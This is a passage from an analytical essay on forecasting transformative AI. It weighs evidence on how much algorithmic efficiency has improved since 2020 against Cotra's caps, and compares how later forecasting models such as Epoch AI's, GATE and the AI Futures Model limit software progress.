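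The lines give very different rates. At one score the compute requirement fell about twofold a year, and at another about 30,000-fold. One critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without those two and got 44-fold for the average and still 16-fold for the median. But he acknowledges the problem with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same range of scores that had apparently taken far less compute, and a week is too short for algorithms to improve tenfold. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because they do more computation while answering. Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

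Developers who are catching up can also use distillation, which matters more for the caps. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Cotra's forecast concerns the first transformative model, which will have no earlier transformative model to learn from. Distillation of this kind would therefore reduce the compute needed to train later copies without bringing the first one closer.

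The caps therefore apply to frontier progress, meaning the compute that old algorithms would have needed to match the best new models. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody trains enormous models with outdated methods. Ho's note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often confuse the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 ones with the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 ones. These two quantities can differ. Cotra's cap is closer to the first, since it starts from the compute a very capable model would need with 2020 algorithms, while most measurements of catch-up are closer to the second.

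*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated the two kinds of progress for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression explains each model's score on a harder version of MMLU by training compute, developer and release period. Among large developers, the least compute used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or 3.9 OOM, in little more than two years. But the improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, and compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

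Compute accounts for most of the total gain because it grew so much, nearly 5,000-fold for the top-scoring models, so that last figure doesn't mean frontier algorithms hardly improved. The caps limit the absolute gain from algorithms, whatever its share of the total. A 7.5-fold gain is 0.88 OOM, and the midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the shared gain was about 3.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues got a larger shared gain, 11-fold, when they repeated the exercise on difficult mathematics problems. Their results fit the threefold rate quite well and give little support to 60-fold as a measure of frontier progress.

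### Gains that began before 2020

A cap counts only algorithmic progress made since 2020, so the threefold rate may be misleading here. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 applies to a training run of 1.3e22 FLOP, which is on the trend for notable models in 2023 but far below that year's largest runs. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the 2022 move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between model size and data, accounts for another 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. All the other improvements in the estimate add a factor of 2.6.

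GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the factor of 352 does not count towards the caps. Removing it leaves about a 9.5-fold gain, just under 1 OOM. Developers had also adopted some of the smaller changes before 2020, so the part that counts is probably a little less. On this accounting, researchers had used up at most half of the smallest caps by 2023 for a run of that size, whereas a steady threefold rate would have nearly exhausted them. The share would be somewhat larger for the biggest models, because the Chinchilla correction saves more as training runs grow.

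Both figures can be right because the advantage of a Transformer over an LSTM grows with scale. As companies trained ever larger Transformers after 2020, their models pulled further ahead of what an LSTM could have done with the same compute, and this can appear as continuing algorithmic progress in a long-run statistical trend. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models trained on more and more compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

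It is hard to say how much of the threefold rate is an illusion of this kind. The 2024 study's data separate the effects of better algorithms and bigger budgets poorly because the biggest budgets came last. The study did include many models from after 2018, trained at different scales, which should in principle help separate the two. Ho accepts that scale-dependence matters but thinks the evidence for its size is weak. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute.

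Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason to think that the figures AI companies use internally are only slightly distorted. He guesses that a company compares each new model with its own algorithms from the year before. In his invented example, a 2026 model takes 3e25 FLOP and the previous year's algorithms would have needed 1e26 to match it, a gain of about threefold. If the company tested the new algorithms at the previous year's smaller scale, it would find a 2.5-fold gain. Because the baseline is only a year old, older inventions can do little to inflate the result. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. If the rumours are accurate, comparisons with LSTMs cannot account for the gains, and companies are using up about 1 OOM of the room under the caps every year.

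A count of separate improvements should also include those that Gundlach and colleagues left out of their total. They estimate that better training data gave a gain of up to threefold, though one study they cite claims tenfold for a carefully filtered dataset. Their period ends in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They quote an Epoch AI estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute. Multiplying 9.5 by 3 for data and by 10 for reasoning gives 285, or 2.5 OOM. Such products tend to be too high, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they measured a gain of 7.9-fold where multiplication predicted 21.7. But the product may also be too low, because it omits pretraining methods from after 2023 and probably includes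 too little for the Chinchilla correction in today's much larger runs.

The Chinchilla correction is hard to apply to Cotra's model because it saves compute only if a smaller network, trained on more data, would suffice. Cotra set the network's size by comparison with the brain, and her formula gives it about two training examples per parameter. The Chinchilla rule is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If her examples are comparable to those tokens, the correction raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized model about tenfold.

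### Improvements with their own ceilings

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and doubts that there is a rapid exponential trend in training efficiency at all. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Including the Chinchilla correction, a factor of 3.7, would bring the total to at most about 1.6 OOM, some of it from before 2020.

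He puts the rest of what people call algorithmic progress into other categories. Engineers adapt software to each new generation of chips, but the gains on any given hardware are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. Other advances let models handle longer texts, and he does not know how to quantify them. Better data also raises performance, but he does not say by how much. Training with human feedback and training on problems with checkable answers give models new abilities, and he thinks efficiency is the wrong measure for these.

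The work on chips also belongs elsewhere in Cotra's model. It lets a project buy more operations for its money, but doesn't reduce the number that training takes, so it affects the price of computation and the limit on that price. Counting it towards an algorithmic cap would overstate how much of that cap has been used.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better use of that hardware for 2.5, learning algorithms for 5 and data for 8. Only the gains from algorithms and data would count towards a cap, and they multiply to 40, or 1.6 OOM in seven years. The split is a guess. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the comparison misses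 any savings that appear only at large scale.

Readers objected to several parts of this. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 on its own. Another argued that training on problems with checkable answers is an efficiency gain, because a smaller model trained this way can match a larger one that wasn't. That seems right for Cotra's purposes, since her requirement is the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability, and any method that lowers that compute should count. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, raised his estimate after the first round of comments.

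Byrnes is mainly interested in an older dispute that bears on the caps. One school, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano, holds that once people try to do something in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. The other expects thousands of person-years of further work to improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first school, though only weakly. This is about the best empirical case anyone has made for small caps. But it supports a ceiling on each method, and Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, which would create room for further algorithmic progress.

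### The fall in pretraining loss during 2026

New data from OpenAI show little sign of a slowdown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict unseen material after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

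In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. On that fit, the loss fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

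If algorithms were levelling off near a cap of 2 or 3 OOM, one would expect the opposite pattern. But loss also falls when companies use more compute, and the record does not separate this effect from algorithmic progress. As a rough conversion, suppose that GPT-4 represented 1 OOM more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so that 1 OOM lowered the loss by 0.08. The further fall to 0.76 would then take about 2 OOM, or more if returns diminish. Larger training runs alone could have supplied 2 OOM. Calculating total algorithmic progress would require knowing how much compute each model's training used, and the record starts two years too late to cover everything since 2020.

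The sudden change in 2026 may also have an ordinary cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the gains built up over the whole period but appeared suddenly, which would be consistent with a steady pace. The measurement may also be unreliable. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series, which the figures may not correct for.

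Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what later training adds. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who published his company's loss curve in reply, stresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss. On a general capability scale, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127. Capabilities therefore improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, even though loss stayed flat.

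This evidence makes a total of 2 to 5 OOM of algorithmic progress since 2020 plausible, with about 3 OOM near the middle. That progress has probably used up the lifetime and short horizon caps. It is about as likely as not to have used up the genome and medium horizon caps, and it has probably not used up the long horizon and evolution caps.

### The largest training run of 2026

To compare today's largest training run with Cotra's medians, we need its effective compute in 2020 terms. No company has published the physical compute of its largest run of 2026, but the trend gives a rough estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and growth of about 4.5-fold a year in the largest runs. Extending that growth to the end of 2026 gives 6e27 FLOP. The fourfold annual growth in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) would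 give 4e27, and the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would give 9e27. The true figure could be nearer 1e27 if other companies fell behind on scaling, as OpenAI did.

The table starts from 6e27 FLOP and ignores the caps.

| Assumed gain since 2020 | Gain (OOM) | Largest 2026 run (2020-equivalent FLOP) | Medians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's halving times | 0.6 to 1 | 2e28 to 7e28 | Lifetime |
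| Count of separate improvements | 2.5 | 2e30 | Lifetime |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 | 1e31 | Lifetime, short horizon (barely) |
| Threefold a year to 2023, then tenfold | 4.9 | 5e32 | Lifetime, short horizon |
| Tenfold a year throughout | 7 | 6e34 | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

Every row exceeds the lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP, and even a run of 1e27 physical FLOP would need only a tenfold gain in efficiency to reach it. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, the largest run also just passes the short horizon median, but with a cap of 2 OOM the same run would be worth only 6e29 FLOP, about a seventeenth of that median. So for the short horizon anchor, whether there is already enough compute for even odds of TAI depends on whether the forecaster applies the cap.

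Economic growth has not risen tenfold. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, under which a training run of this size had at least even odds of being large enough to produce transformative AI. This evidence is not decisive, because Cotra's date is when the compute becomes affordable, and a new model would need time to change the economy.

### What an overrun would count against

If training has become 2,000 times as efficient since 2020, at least one of three claims is false: that the medium horizon anchor is right, that its cap is 3 OOM, and that language models are a good guide to how much compute training TAI will take. The measurement does not show which one is false, so someone who is very confident in the cap can reasonably give up the anchor instead.

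The choice greatly affects the forecast because the two corrections move it in opposite directions. A forecaster who keeps the caps has to move weight from the four anchors with caps of 2 or 3 OOM to the long horizon and evolution anchors, which still have room for further progress. Learning that algorithms improved faster than expected then makes the forecast later. If the forecaster instead keeps the weights and raises the caps, the dates for the medium horizon anchor and those above it get earlier.

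The first response has some logic, since Cotra's own argument implies that finding more room for algorithmic progress than expected is a reason to think the requirement was high. But that argument is looser than the estimates behind the requirements, so the caps are the weaker input when the two conflict. The lifetime anchor is an exception, because the absence of TAI is separate evidence against it.

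The third claim is also open to doubt, because Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks applies to an overrun measured on language models. Companies spend heavily on data for the tasks their models are tested on, so the compute needed for a given score may fall faster than the compute needed for broad competence. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models generalise to some extent. If a third of the measured progress, in orders of magnitude (OOM), failed to carry over to TAI, a measured gain of 3.3 OOM would shrink to 2.2, still above the two smallest caps but well below the medium horizon cap.

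## How later forecasting models limit software progress

Forecasters who have built models since 2020 have also had to decide how much algorithms can improve. They had more data than Cotra on the pace of progress, but little more on its limit. Most used the same limit however much computation they thought TAI would need, and some limited progress mainly by assuming that research gets harder.

### A limit from a poll

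In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecasting model with the same outline as Cotra's. Its compute requirement comes from the Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws instead of biology. These laws relate a language model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much training a model would need before human judges struggled to tell its scientific writing from an expert's.

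The model includes an "algorithmic progress limit", the largest total gain that algorithms can make from 2023 onwards. Each run of the simulation draws a new limit from a lognormal distribution with a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude and an 80% range of 2.2 to 12. A commenter on Cotra's draft had asked for a broad distribution like this.

Even the median is above Cotra's evolution cap, though it counts progress from 2023 rather than 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, they had gained 1.4 OOM by 2023, which brings the median total since 2020 to 6.6 OOM. At that pace, a cap of 6.6 OOM would not delay Cotra's medium horizon date, but it would delay the long horizon and evolution dates. Threefold annual gains since 2023 would total 1.9 OOM by the end of 2026, which would rule out only about the lowest 6% of the distribution.

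Epoch AI first took both the pace and the limit of software progress from internal polls. In July 2023 it replaced the poll for the pace with a measured rate for image recognition, multiplied by a polled factor for how well that rate carries over to transformative AI, but it kept the poll for the limit. Cotra also had data for the pace but not for the total. The 80% range from the poll on the limit spans nearly 10 orders of magnitude, which shows how unsure the respondents were, but the poll gives no reason to prefer a limit of 5 orders of magnitude to one of 10.

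The simulation draws the limit and the compute requirement independently. A high limit is equally likely whether TAI needs little computation or a lot, so the simulation applies the uniform-cap rule with uncertainty added. The pace is also independent of the limit.

Progress approaches the limit according to

actual gain = L × (1 − e^(−G/L))

where G is the gain that algorithms would have made without a limit and L is the largest gain possible, both as multiples. If L is 100,000, or 5 OOM, then the limit takes away only 5% of a 10,000-fold gain. When G reaches 100,000, the actual gain is about 63,000, or 4.8 OOM. The limit therefore has almost no effect until the last order of magnitude, much like an abrupt cap.

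### A ceiling that slows progress from the start

Epoch AI used a different curve in *GATE* (2025), a larger model of how investment in AI and the growth of the economy affect each other. Software improves as companies spend on research, and its growth slows in proportion to the distance left:

growth in software efficiency = (growth without a limit) × (OOM left before the maximum) ÷ (OOM available at the start)

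Under the GATE formula, the same research produces half as much growth once software is halfway to the maximum. Suppose that the maximum is 5 OOM and that algorithms would otherwise gain 0.5 OOM a year. After ten years, an abrupt cap allows the full 5 OOM and the Direct Approach formula gives 4.8, but the GATE formula gives only 3.2, rising to 4.3 after twenty years. The choice of maximum therefore affects the GATE forecast long before software gets near it.

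Users of *GATE* can set the maximum on software progress themselves. *GATE* concludes that such a maximum very probably exists, because computing faces physical limits and the best algorithms for many standard problems already match a proved lower bound on how running time grows. This is a good argument that a limit exists, but it doesn't show how large the limit is.

Hardware limits are easier to set than software limits because computers use energy and give off heat, whereas no physical law determines how many operations it takes to learn something. The same model limits the world's usable computation to 2e38 FLOP a year, the amount that chips of the highest theoretical efficiency could perform with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. One can dispute the 1%, but anyone can check the calculation.

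In GATE, the compute needed to automate all work is a separate setting that does not appear in the equation for software growth. Assuming that TAI requires more compute therefore does not change the software maximum.

### Hard caps and diminishing returns

GATE's equations can also make each improvement harder to find than the last. These diminishing returns can look like a cap for decades, but extra research affects the two differently. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates diminishing returns with an example. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the example, an AI system does all the research, starting with one copy, and each copy writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies. The next doubling takes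 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The number of papers needed triples each time while the number of copies only doubles, so the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

If this pattern continued, ten doublings, or about 3 OOM, would take 19 years, and the eleventh would take almost ten more. With ten times as much hardware, and so ten times as many copies, the eleventh would take about a year. The slowdown might look like a cap of 3 OOM, but under a true cap, no amount of hardware or research could produce the eleventh doubling.

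In a second version of the example, each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then get faster. Ten take less than eight months, and the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that could follow once AI systems design better AI systems. A model that allows this feedback loop needs a limit, and the limit determines how far the explosion goes. Cotra's model has no such loop, so its caps affect only the date when TAI becomes affordable.

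Forethought measures diminishing returns by the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Researchers can estimate this number from past progress, but they can't detect a cap until progress nears it. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (90% range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. For AI software in general, including new capabilities, Forethought guesses 1 to 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms.

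At the image recognition figure of 1.4, a gain of 3 OOM takes about 140 times as much cumulative research as people have already done. At the ends of the range, it takes 18 or 5,600 times as much. So a forecaster can ask how much research people will do instead of where algorithmic progress will stop.

Slow growth in research could justify small caps, though Cotra did not use this argument. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI research had always grown at 5% and continued to do so, cumulative research would rise about 50-fold between 2020 and 2100. With returns to research of 1.4, algorithms would improve by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Growth of 10% would give 4.6 orders of magnitude. These totals are close to the range of Cotra's caps, but they hold only while research grows slowly. AI research has recently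 grown much faster, and AI systems that do the research could raise the total far higher. The totals also do not vary with the anchor, unless returns to research do.

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, limits software progress through both diminishing returns and a ceiling. It estimates the compute requirement much as Cotra does, but the ceiling is a separate input, so a higher requirement does not raise the ceiling.

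The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, has no maximum in its equation for software efficiency. Writing S for efficiency, the rule is

yearly growth rate of S = (research effort) ÷ S^β

where β measures how quickly research gets harder. With Lifland's central settings, β is about 0.3, so after each tenfold gain, researchers need about twice as much effort to keep up the same growth rate. After 3 OOM they need about eight times as much, and after 10 OOM about a thousand times as much. Research effort depends on coding, on computation for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model does limit how good research taste can become, so progress eventually slows even when AI does all the research. To estimate how much effective compute is necessary to automate coding, it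 extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. That requirement does not change β.

A shortage of computation could also hold algorithms back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the power supply. At recent rates, algorithms become 5.4 times as efficient for every tenfold increase in training compute, so four such increases would bring a gain of about 1,000-fold. This equals Cotra's medium horizon cap of 3 OOM, but it starts in 2025, covers one decade, and has a different basis, the assumption that algorithms advance only as far as growing compute allows. If AI speeds up its own development, the same paper allows for a billionfold gain over that decade.

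### Distance from the brain

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the final limit by comparing models with the human brain. It supposes that a future model trained with 1e29 FLOP is as capable as a person. A human lifetime takes about 1e24 FLOP, so algorithms could improve by another 5 OOM before models learned as efficiently as people do.

The paper places the final limit well beyond that. Brains cannot use some methods that computers can, such as applying the same set of connections to many parts of an image. They also seem to get too little experience for their size. If the best balance between size and data in AI systems also holds for brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime provides. Forethought adds that humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, so there is little reason to expect the limit to lie just above the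 level of the first AI that can match them.

Unlike the limits in the other later models, this one depends on how much compute TAI requires. If the paper had assumed 1e28 FLOP for the human-level model, the gap would be 4 OOM, and with 1e34 FLOP it would be 10 OOM. Each extra OOM required adds an OOM of possible progress, which follows from the common-floor rule with the brain as the floor. The estimate counts only progress made after AI reaches human level, so any algorithmic progress between 2020 and that date would be additional. Like any comparison with a lifetime of learning, it also leaves out what a child inherits.

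Researchers may stop well short of what is possible, so a gap of 5 OOM is an upper bound on progress rather than a forecast. The paper suggests that someone with no idea where progress will end could spread their probability evenly over the doublings between zero and the limit. The expected gain would then be half the distance, or 2.5 OOM. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the factor of a half comes from the even spread, not from evidence about research.

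Estimates of how far software efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level rest on opinion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses guesses that one author collected from various people about what improvements were possible and how large each gain would be. The author then had others review the answers. One item, a factor of 3 to 30, covers all the improvements that nobody had named. The author added it after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental advances were possible, and later described it as "especially ungrounded". Leaving it out would have amounted to setting it to 1, which would have been no better supported. Critics can at least dispute the named improvements one at a time, which they cannot do with Cotra's caps or a polled total.

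### What a proof would need

Computer scientists can sometimes prove how much further an algorithm could be improved. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied algorithm families, each of which contains the known methods for solving one problem. According to Forethought's summary of their results for large inputs, close to half of the families barely improved over several decades, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. A proved lower bound shows whether a family has stood still because its algorithms are already as good as possible or because nobody has found a better one.

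Sorting a list is a standard example. A million items can stand in 1,000,000! different orders. A comparison of two items has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method that relies on comparisons may therefore need about 18.5 million comparisons. A simple method that compares every pair of items makes about 500 billion, so its room for improvement is 4.4 OOM. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, never needs more than 19 million, and no future comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5%.

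This bound is a cap in exactly Cotra's sense, and it has been proved. But it applies only under the stated rules. If the items are whole numbers, a program can avoid the bound by sorting them by their digits instead of comparing them to one another.

Nobody has proved a useful bound of this kind for training a general learner. The first obstacle is that nobody has stated the problem precisely. The task is not specified, because TAI is defined by its effect on the economy rather than by a list of questions with correct answers. The training data are not specified either, since a learner could get raw text, careful lessons or a simulated world. There is also no fixed standard of success, such as a limit on how often the system may fail and on which jobs.

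A theorist would also have to decide what knowledge the designers may build into a program. Suppose the task is fixed and some network with 3e14 parameters can do it. A program that already contains the right parameters only has to write them out, which takes about 3e14 operations, 20 OOM below the medium horizon requirement of 2020. Nobody knows those parameters, so nobody can write this program, but it satisfies a definition that counts only training computation. To exclude it, the theorist must limit what the designers know in advance, which raises the same question as the dispute over what a child inherits.

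Learning theorists have proved how many examples certain precisely defined problems require. These results usually concern the hardest case in a class of tasks, and the real world may be much easier to learn. Many lower bounds on running time describe only how the work grows with the size of the input and ignore constant factors. An algorithm can match such a bound even if it could still be made 1,000 times faster, a gain of 3 OOM that would equal Cotra's entire medium horizon cap.

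### How the methods compare

| Model | What limits software | Size of the limit | Does it rise with the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | A cap for each anchor | 2 to 5 OOM from 2020 | Yes, by about 0.23 OOM per OOM |
| Direct Approach (2023) | A ceiling with little effect until the end | Median 5.2 OOM from 2023 | No |
| Davidson (2023) | Diminishing returns and a ceiling | An input to the model | No |
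| GATE (2025) | Diminishing returns and a ceiling that slows progress from the start | The user's choice | No |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | The efficiency of human learning, and a higher limit beyond it | 5 OOM after human-level AI to match the brain | Yes, one for one |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Diminishing returns and a limit on research taste | No maximum for software efficiency | No |

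Expert judgment, which Cotra used, can account for features of a particular anchor that a general rule would miss, but nobody else can tell how the expert got from the reasons to the number. A poll such as Epoch AI's reduces the influence of one person and makes the uncertainty explicit. If everyone in the poll has seen the same limited evidence, though, adding more people adds little information. Epoch AI's distribution is still an improvement on a single number, because it gives some weight to limits of both 2 and 12 OOM.

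If the brain is a fair comparison, it shows that algorithms can improve by at least a certain amount. A mathematically proven lower bound on the computation required would set a maximum on that improvement. A forecaster with both could confine the cap to a range, but only the brain comparison is currently available.

Knowing both limits exactly would not settle the forecast, because it depends on how much of the possible progress researchers have made by a given year. Estimates of returns to research bear on that more directly than any cap, and each new year of data can correct them. But they are least reliable far outside the range of past experience, where a forecast to 2100 has to extend them.
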